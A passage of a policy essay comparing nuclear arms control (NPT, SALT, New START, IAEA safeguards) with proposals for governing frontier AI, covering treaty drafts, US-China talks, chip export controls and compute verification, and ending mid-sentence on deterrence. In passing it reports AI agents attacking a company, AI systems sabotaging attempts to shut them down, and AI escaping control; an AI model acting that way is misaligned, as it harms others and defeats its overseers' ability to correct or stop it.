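- **Article IV:** every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to share the technology should do so.
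- **Article VI:** every member must "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.

The exchange is uneven. The five nuclear states promise not to give their weapons away, which they had little wish to do, while the other members promise never to own any. The treaty's compulsory inspections apply only to the states without weapons. In return, those states get help with nuclear power and the Article VI promise of negotiations on disarmament. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes the bargain as the nuclear states agreeing to disarm eventually if the others stay non-nuclear. But Article VI has no deadline, and a government can negotiate for decades without dismantling a warhead.

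The International Court of Justice read the article more strictly in 1996, in an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. They split evenly on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not say whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Any state might face such a case, so this possible exception doesn't justify limiting the bomb to five states. The opinion isn't binding, and the nuclear states have not concluded the disarmament negotiations it calls for.

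India never signed the NPT. A few months after its nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He objected to a permanent division of the world into states that may rely on nuclear weapons and states that may not, and asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. His argument repeats Waltz's challenge, but it comes from a government with an interest in the answer. India weakened its protest somewhat by joining the nuclear-armed states itself. In 2008 it also obtained an exemption that let it buy civil nuclear technology, much of what Article IV offers, without giving up its weapons as Article II would require.

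Even so, nearly every country has joined the treaty, which now has 191 members. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it was more of a signal than a barrier. He credits its later success to other measures. The superpowers protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, suppliers tightened export controls after India's first test in 1974, and countries that tried to build a bomb faced the threat of sanctions or attack. He thinks a shared norm may have mattered even more. Regional treaties, beginning with Latin America's in 1967, let governments show their neighbours that they weren't seeking the bomb.

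States without nuclear weapons therefore benefit from one another's restraint under the NPT, whatever the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do. Brazil may be better off without a bomb if Argentina has none either, regardless of US policy. I think this is the best answer to the charge of nuclear apartheid, but it is least convincing for India, whose neighbour China is one of the five.

Members review the treaty every five years or so. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

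### Limits that bound both superpowers

In 1972, Washington and Moscow went beyond Article VI's promise to negotiate. An agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers each side had for long-range missiles, and a separate treaty limited defences against such missiles. Each side could check the other's launchers with its own satellites. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* appeared soon afterwards. Its foreword recommended the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks.

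Later treaties went further. A 1987 agreement abolished a class of shorter-range missiles. New START, which the two governments signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases.

In these agreements, each government accepted the same limit it wanted the other to accept. Both still kept far more nuclear weapons than any other country, and countries without nuclear weapons gained only a somewhat safer world.

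Most of the system is now gone. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Albertson (2026) writes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* that New START had become a "hollow shell" by the time it expired in February 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026) note in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that there are no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. The NPT and the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water still apply, but neither limits how many warheads the United States or Russia may have.

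Experts disagree about what should replace New START. Kroenig and Marine want a three-way agreement because they expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Albertson still sees value in a treaty between Washington and Moscow, but wants it to focus on inspections and sharing information, without numerical limits. The nuclear powers that people cite as a model for AI now accept much less restraint than they did ten years ago.

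### AI proposals on each model

Hatz reviews several AI proposals that draw on this history. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that AI may need governance as ambitious as the international control that Americans proposed in 1946. They also describe a less radical arrangement, NPT+, which combines non-proliferation with norms on how states that have the technology may use it. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that don't take part.

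Two other proposals would bind the leaders more directly. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower progress in AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies he wants to slow down, but most of the other authors have no frontier AI to give up. The last column of the table therefore shows what the leading country would lose.

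| Proposal | Who may keep building | What other states receive | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control | Only an international body | Assurance that no rival has the technology alone | Its national projects |
| NPT+ | States that already have the technology | The leaders' promise to follow norms of use | Some uses, but not the technology |
| Chips for Peace | States that join and regulate their developers | A share of the benefits, if they join | Freedom to build without safety rules |
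| MIRI's draft | Nobody, above a set scale of training | Equal limits on the leader, and continued use of existing AI | Its larger future models |
| Amodei's plan | Existing developers, but more slowly | Limits on the leader's speed, but no advanced chips | Some speed, but not its lead |

International control requires the most from the leader, and probably also the most unusual circumstances. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that governments take such radical schemes seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. The 1946 delegates met less than a year after Hiroshima, but governments may get no such warning about AI.

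The proposals that follow the NPT are more familiar, but they share its inequality. Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. The benefits these proposals offer also carry a risk. O'Keefe named his plan after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that some of that technology, and some of the people trained under the programme, ended up in weapons projects. This risk may be easier to avoid with AI, because a leader can share medicines that AI helped to discover, or let foreigners use a model over the internet, without giving them the chips or the model itself.

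OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". They wanted inspection of any project above a certain level of capability or compute, which would have included their own. This is stricter than the nuclear arrangement, because Article III of the NPT exempts the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from compulsory inspection. An exact copy would exempt the leading AI developers. Robichaud doubts that the model fits. The IAEA knows what a safe civil reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb, while experts don't agree on which AI activities are unsafe. Separating civil from military work would also miss much of the danger, because a civil AI system could escape control too.

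MIRI's draft is closer to a ban than to the NPT. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence and tracks chips to check that members comply. MIRI admits that the political will doesn't yet exist. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a ban on the grounds that superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and nobody could use it as a tool. If that is right, it would make no sense to allow only some states to have superintelligence, because none of them would control it.

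Amodei does not want to stop. He argues that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, has accelerated progress since about the summer of 2026. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His plan has three steps:

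1. AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

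The third step has four levels, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as running from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the levels in between as agreements among governments to test powerful models before release and, later, to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei models that limit on SALT. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

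Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November it went further and delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company also bars any new model that advances the frontier from doing research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

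McNamara discusses a similar Cold War idea for reducing tension, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps trying to persuade the others to reciprocate. He expected the European Union to try this with AI, since the EU is behind and has less to lose.

One of the leaders gives up more by making a concession, but this one is modest. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead. Only Anthropic gives up those six weeks, not the country as a whole. Google, another American company, released four new frontier models between mid-October and late November.

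### Agreements that preserve a lead

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND conclude from the Baruch Plan of 1946 that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They contrast the plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint.

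Amodei's plan is vulnerable to this objection. He wants American companies to slow down, but also wants the United States to widen its lead over China during the next three to five years. His plan would restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models by training on their answers. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express column makes a similar complaint on behalf of India, which it ranks third in the AI race, because every measure that slows China would also slow India.

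Amodei argues that American companies shouldn't slow down if Chinese ones can carry on and close the gap. He also believes a longer lead would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. The first point is hard to dispute for anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but the second is much less certain. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb.

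The same column cites a formal model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that yields four situations. Both players pause in one and both race in another. In a third, both would rather pause but fear that the other will exploit them, as two reluctant holders might. In the last, which the columnist thinks Amodei has in mind, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to overtake it. According to the model, that situation ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not end it. If so, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more to bring about an agreement than another export control would. But the model can't predict how Chinese leaders would interpret evidence from their main rival.

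The form of the limit also affects which country benefits. If both countries may improve their AI at the same maximum speed, the one in front stays in front indefinitely. A ceiling on the scale of training, as in MIRI's draft, lets the country behind catch up until both reach the ceiling. Beijing would therefore probably find a ceiling easier to accept than a speed limit, and Washington would find it harder.

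Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give up throttling in exchange for a deal on pace that binds both countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would instead seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If those controls stay in place whatever China signs, they give China no reason to sign.

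### Whether anyone can count and cap AI

In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, whereas AI is a general industrial capability that depends on compute, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. They add that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this case.

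They also expect China to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the poor Soviet record on arms control. China is behind in the most advanced models and hardware, so they think it supports regulation to slow the United States down. They want Washington to deny China and its allies as much AI capability as it can and to develop its own as fast as possible.

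The New Indian Express column makes a similar point against Amodei. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators inside the companies to solve this problem domestically. The column doubts their independence because the companies invite them in, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator. It is also hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing letting the other's inspectors work in its best laboratory.

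The objection is strong against a limit on self-improvement, but it doesn't rule out every agreement. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because governments couldn't detect them reliably from a distance, and it still ended most of the fallout from testing. An AI agreement could likewise begin with what outsiders can observe. Robichaud suggests starting with compute, because the large server clusters that train advanced models can be located, although it is hard to tell what they are being used for. Nuclear verification also improved after the IAEA missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The agency drew up stricter rules, now in force in about 140 states, that give inspectors more information and quicker access.

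Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on chips being scarce and traceable enough for the United States to keep them from China. Their position is consistent, because a seller can refuse to supply a factory without being able to see inside it. But their evidence of evasion, which includes smuggled servers and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, also counts against their policy. They cite estimates that these technological chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. As the United States loses this advantage, it will have less to offer in exchange for an agreement.

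They aren't hypocrites by the standards of the previous section. They ask openly for an American advantage and don't claim that China would be wrong to want the same. But they assume that the United States can control what it builds, even though they describe AI systems that sabotaged attempts to shut them down.

### Talks between the United States and China

At their summit in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached what McNamara calls a nebulous agreement to talk more about AI. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement applied equally to both countries, but it included no means of verification and required them to give up little, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision.

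Both governments then pursued their own plans. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would emphasize sharing technology. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules. The proposal resembles Gromyko's answer to Baruch in that it would begin with what the trailing country most wants.

Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject again in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay. But neither government agreed to build less or more slowly, and Trump had already rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

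Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk and have interviewed arms control negotiators, don't expect a treaty if things continue as they are. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris explains that the Senate would have to ratify one by a two-thirds majority. He expects an AI disaster with a large death toll to send Trump and Xi into direct talks instead, and worries that the United States still couldn't confirm that China had stopped. The Cuban Missile Crisis had a somewhat similar effect. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the following year, in 1963, but didn't agree on the first limits on their missiles until 1972.

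## Controlling AI chips as fissile material is controlled

A ceiling on AI training and an embargo on a rival's AI both depend on knowing where the advanced chips are. The nuclear precedent is the control of enriched uranium and plutonium. In 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives argued publicly about whether that precedent applies to chips.

In January, at Davos, Dario Amodei called letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him in April. Patel suggested that compute was more like enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. Huang rejected that too,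 saying, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." In May he told Stanford students that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his own children but recommends atomic bombs to nobody (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*).

Amodei's essays and interviews suggest roughly this argument:

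1. Powerful AI will soon affect the balance of power about as much as nuclear weapons did.
2. Whether a country's companies can build it depends largely on how many advanced chips they can get.
3. China can't make enough good chips of its own for some years.
4. The Chinese government would use such AI to dominate others and to repress its own people.
5. So the United States should not sell China advanced chips.

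He made the second point to Jordan Schneider, saying that access to chips would decide whether Chinese companies could keep making near-frontier models. On the third point, Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States is "many years ahead" in chipmaking.

Huang's argument starts from the opposite view of China's industry:

1. China already has enough chips, electricity and researchers to build dangerous AI.
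2. So refusing to sell it chips would not prevent that.
3. Refusing would give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei the world's second-largest computing market, and developers elsewhere might come to build on Chinese hardware.
4. So the United States should keep the best chips for itself and compete in China with the others.

Both men had money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors are short of chips. Huang asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose a whole market so that another could gain. But Amodei was also criticising a company that supplies Anthropic with chips and is one of its major investors.

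### Which objections count against the comparison

Huang's point about ordinary users is a valid objection to Amodei's own remark, because selling a chip is not like selling a warhead. It is a much weaker objection to Patel's version, because enriched uranium also fuels power stations. In addition, most of Huang's billion users own graphics cards for games, whereas the dispute was about processors for data centres.

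The claim that China can make its own chips does not refute even the crude comparison. North Korea makes its own bombs, and people don't treat that as a reason to sell it more. The claim does weaken the case for export controls, because refusing to sell chips achieves less when the buyer has an alternative. How much less depends on how good China's chips are and how many it can make. Patel cited estimates that China produces about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and put Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half of an H200. Huang replied that China could use more chips and run them on its abundant electricity.

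Prices suggest that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang overstated China's supply of AI chips. In May he said that China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that much if they had plenty of equally good chips.

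Huang made a stronger point when he accused his critics of assuming that any compute at all would be disastrous. Compute has no equivalent of the physical threshold a state crosses when it has enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Patel accepted this but argued that each additional chip still helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. An official licensing chips therefore has to choose a limit and defend it, without the rough physical guide available for uranium.

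Neither man mentioned that China is one of the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. A closer precedent for denying chips to China is the West's Cold War embargo on exporting advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. It was meant to slow a nuclear-armed rival, and nobody presented it as a rule for both sides.

### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

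Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most nuclear power stations need 3–5%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the proportion by passing uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes only slightly. A state that starts with natural uranium therefore needs an industrial plant and usually many months. Enriching natural uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, so a state that already has a large stock of enriched uranium can finish much faster.

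A state under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it. Inspectors then check the books against the material, much as auditors check a warehouse:

- They add what a plant received to what it had at the start, and subtract what it shipped out.
- They compare the result with what they find by weighing containers and analysing samples.
- They put seals and cameras on stored material, so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit.
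- They wipe surfaces for dust, because single particles can reveal enrichment that the operator never declared.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of fissile material, receives 40 and ships 50, it should have 90. If inspectors find 88, they have to explain the missing 2 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

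At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors make up for this with cameras, seals and unannounced visits, but a state can still build an undeclared plant.

### The equivalent steps for chips

**Manufacture.** Uranium ore is fairly common, and the main difficulty for a state seeking nuclear weapons is enriching it. Silicon is even more common, but very few companies can turn it into advanced AI chips. AI Frontiers points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. A government that can influence these three companies can learn roughly how many advanced chips exist and who first bought them. AI Frontiers expects this concentration to be temporary, because export controls give excluded countries a strong reason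 to develop substitutes. Centrifuges spread in a similar way after A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses licences to control which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. For several years its rules had a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. Renting creates a problem for chip controls that uranium controls do not have, because someone who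 rents chips for three months can return them and keep the model they trained.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission. American nuclear agreements similarly require a country to get consent before it enriches or reprocesses material that the United States supplied.

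Chips are easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units, and a manufacturer can give each one a serial number. An inspector who finds 9,990 chips where the register lists 10,000 can rule out measurement error, but finding the missing ten is difficult. In May 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors raided 12 locations in the island's first criminal case over AI chip smuggling and accused three people of using forged documents to send Nvidia servers to mainland China, according to The Next Web (2026).

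A chip could help reveal its location by answering signals from trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within about 1,000 km of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The method works only if the owner can't copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

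**Locating data centres.** A big AI cluster is probably harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A centrifuge plant that can produce enough material for a bomb each year needs far less power and may fit underground. A stockpile of chips is also less useful without enough power to run it. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from August 2026, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them.

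Checking training runs is the hardest step, because training and ordinary use look alike from outside. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a method. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would record the data and settings, and inspectors would later rerun small parts of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. If a developer omitted a large run, some chips would contain snapshots that didn't match any declared run. The scheme fails if a state has enough unregistered chips, as nuclear accounting does with undeclared material.

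### Research on verification

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was one of the first detailed studies of whether such checks could support a treaty. He reviewed how states had verified three types of nuclear agreement, then considered AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. He thought that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, at an acceptable price. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, so they could expand it quickly if they later found the political will.

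*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute is a better target for control than data or algorithms because it is detectable and quantifiable, its owners can keep others from using it, and few companies produce it. The paper compares compute to uranium, but it also describes limits on what governments can do through compute. Better hardware and algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the systems it was meant to cover. Some specialised models, such as those for biology, could be dangerous without using much compute. Close monitoring of compute could also invade people's privacy and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring.

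The last problem is milder for uranium inspectors. Weighing uranium at a fuel plant reveals little about a country's citizens, but a data centre's records may include their medical questions and their employers' trade secrets.

Baker returned to the subject with Kulp and other colleagues at RAND in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent methods:

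- One relies on security features built into the chips.
- Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips.
- Three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers.

Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But engineers had not yet built or properly tested many of the devices, so the study supports a research programme more than an immediate treaty.

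A more recent essay in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the two governments needn't wait for that technology because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would solve the technical problem but make agreement politically harder, because auditors with enough access to find a hidden training run could also learn how to copy the model. They would still have to find any company or laboratory that a government had left off the list.

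One new technique for inferring which chips a model was trained on doesn't require anybody's permission. In November 2026 The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The technique is a little like tracing uranium to its source by analysing a sample. But it only works on models whose developers publish the weights, and it can't show where the chips were. A Chinese company might have smuggled them in or rented them in Malaysia when that seemed to be legal.

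### Copying, theft and falling costs

The comparison with uranium fails once a model has been trained, because anyone who obtains the model's file can make as many copies as they like, which a thief can't do with uranium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Copying also makes the theft of a model impossible to detect by stocktaking. A careful inspector may notice that plutonium is missing, but when someone copies a model, the original stays where it was. A government could know where every chip in the country is and still not know that a rival has its companies' best model.

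Developers also publish models deliberately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. If so, a government that withholds chips to keep a new capability from a rival can expect a rough equivalent to be published within about four months. Nobody can take back a published model, and a country that downloads it avoids the cost of training.

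The four-month lag is an average over general measures of capability. Open-weight models may trail by longer in the abilities that worry governments most, and a developer could decide not to publish a dangerous model. The lag may also understate what export controls can do. If Chinese developers trained some of the leading open-weight models on forbidden chips, as the study of Blackwell patterns suggests, they kept up partly by evading the controls, and the lag might have been longer under a stricter embargo.

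A country also needs chips to run a model, even if it got the model free. Patel made this point to Huang about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, saying that a million copies of a hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand. An embargo may therefore limit how widely a rival can use a capability even after the capability has spread. The embargo matters much less for lighter use. AI Frontiers notes that states have little reason to collect restricted chips if open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

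Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less compute over time. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch, estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute language models needed for this about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be matched in two years with about 12,500 of the same chips. Better bomb designs have only somewhat reduced the amount of fissile material needed, because physics limits how far it can fall.

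Denying chips to a rival therefore mostly delays it. A delay of a few months can be valuable. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public and gave some companies early access so they could fix the flaws before others found them. But a government that controls chips like uranium probably can't keep a capability from a determined rival for decades.

### What happened to the H200

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules, which barred the H200. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could receive the chip. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review each licence application instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

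Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these shipments. Exports could not reduce the supply for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. A 25% tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States on the way.

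The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government then held up the imports because it wanted the companies to rely less on American technology. In July more buyers had licences, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent by August. In November people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

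Nvidia has published only a sales figure. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost at most $4,000, which is far too little. At a year-old mainland price of about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold most of the Hong Kong chips in another quarter or not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters's sources may be wrong. Probably tens of thousands of chips reached mainland data centres through licensed sales.

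On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no settlement over chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had threatened countermeasures against the new American rule and could again restrict exports of rare earths. Most countries that want uranium cannot put similar pressure on their suppliers.

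This episode partly supports both men. Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted, which fits Huang's warning that controls push China to build up its own industry. But a government wouldn't need to keep the H200 out if Huawei's chips could compete with it. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, yet Chinese companies were still eager to buy it.

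### Denial, and inspection that binds both sides

Suppose every advanced chip reported its location and every large data centre kept a register of its customers. The United States could use this system to keep chips away from China, and would then need no information about American data centres. Or the two countries could use it to enforce a ceiling on training, as in several of the treaty proposals, with both reporting to inspectors they had agreed on. The same chips and registers might serve either purpose, with changes only to the list of who must report.

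American policy so far has been to deny chips to China. Even the licences of January 2026 capped H200 sales to China in proportion to sales in the United States, and put no limit on the American sales. If American companies bought twice as many H200s, Nvidia could sell twice as many to China. Such a cap protects the American lead without restraining AI development as a whole.

A country can sincerely support denying chips to others as a stopgap, just as a reluctant nuclear power can keep its weapons while a rival has them. Its case would be more convincing if it also said what inspections it would accept at home. Amodei supports both export controls and verified limits on the pace of AI development, and would keep the controls even with the limits in place.

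Mutual inspection requires more trust in the equipment than an embargo does, because under an embargo only the exporter has to trust the chip's data. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied this. A treaty would need devices that engineers from both countries had examined, and possibly built together.

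The nuclear powers did take a small step in this direction. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA, although the NPT would not require it, to answer complaints that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. The offer excluded sites with direct national security significance, so the United States gave up little. An American president could make a similar offer for commercial data centres, but the United States would give up much more, because private companies train the most capable models there.

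## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it

An embargo on chips slows a rival down and inspection shows what it is doing, but neither may stop a government that means to dominate the world through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect other great powers to stop such a government by sabotaging its AI project. They call the stand-off they foresee Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think it could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

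### The fear and the ladder

Suppose an American company is close to building superintelligence and no Chinese company is. The Chinese government has two things to fear. If the Americans keep control of the new AI, it may design weapons that China can't counter, perhaps including a way to disable China's nuclear missiles. If they lose control of it, it could endanger China along with everyone else. American promises wouldn't reassure it much, because nobody could enforce them once the United States was that powerful. The U.S. government would have the same fears about a Chinese project.

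Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how a small lead could become decisive. The two countries' AI may be only months apart, but a country that handed all its AI research over to AI systems might improve them so fast that nobody could catch up. They call this an "intelligence recursion". A rival would have to notice a recursion, or preparations for one, in time to interrupt it, so it would watch data centres, chip purchases and the work of leading researchers.

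If it saw something alarming, it could respond in steps:

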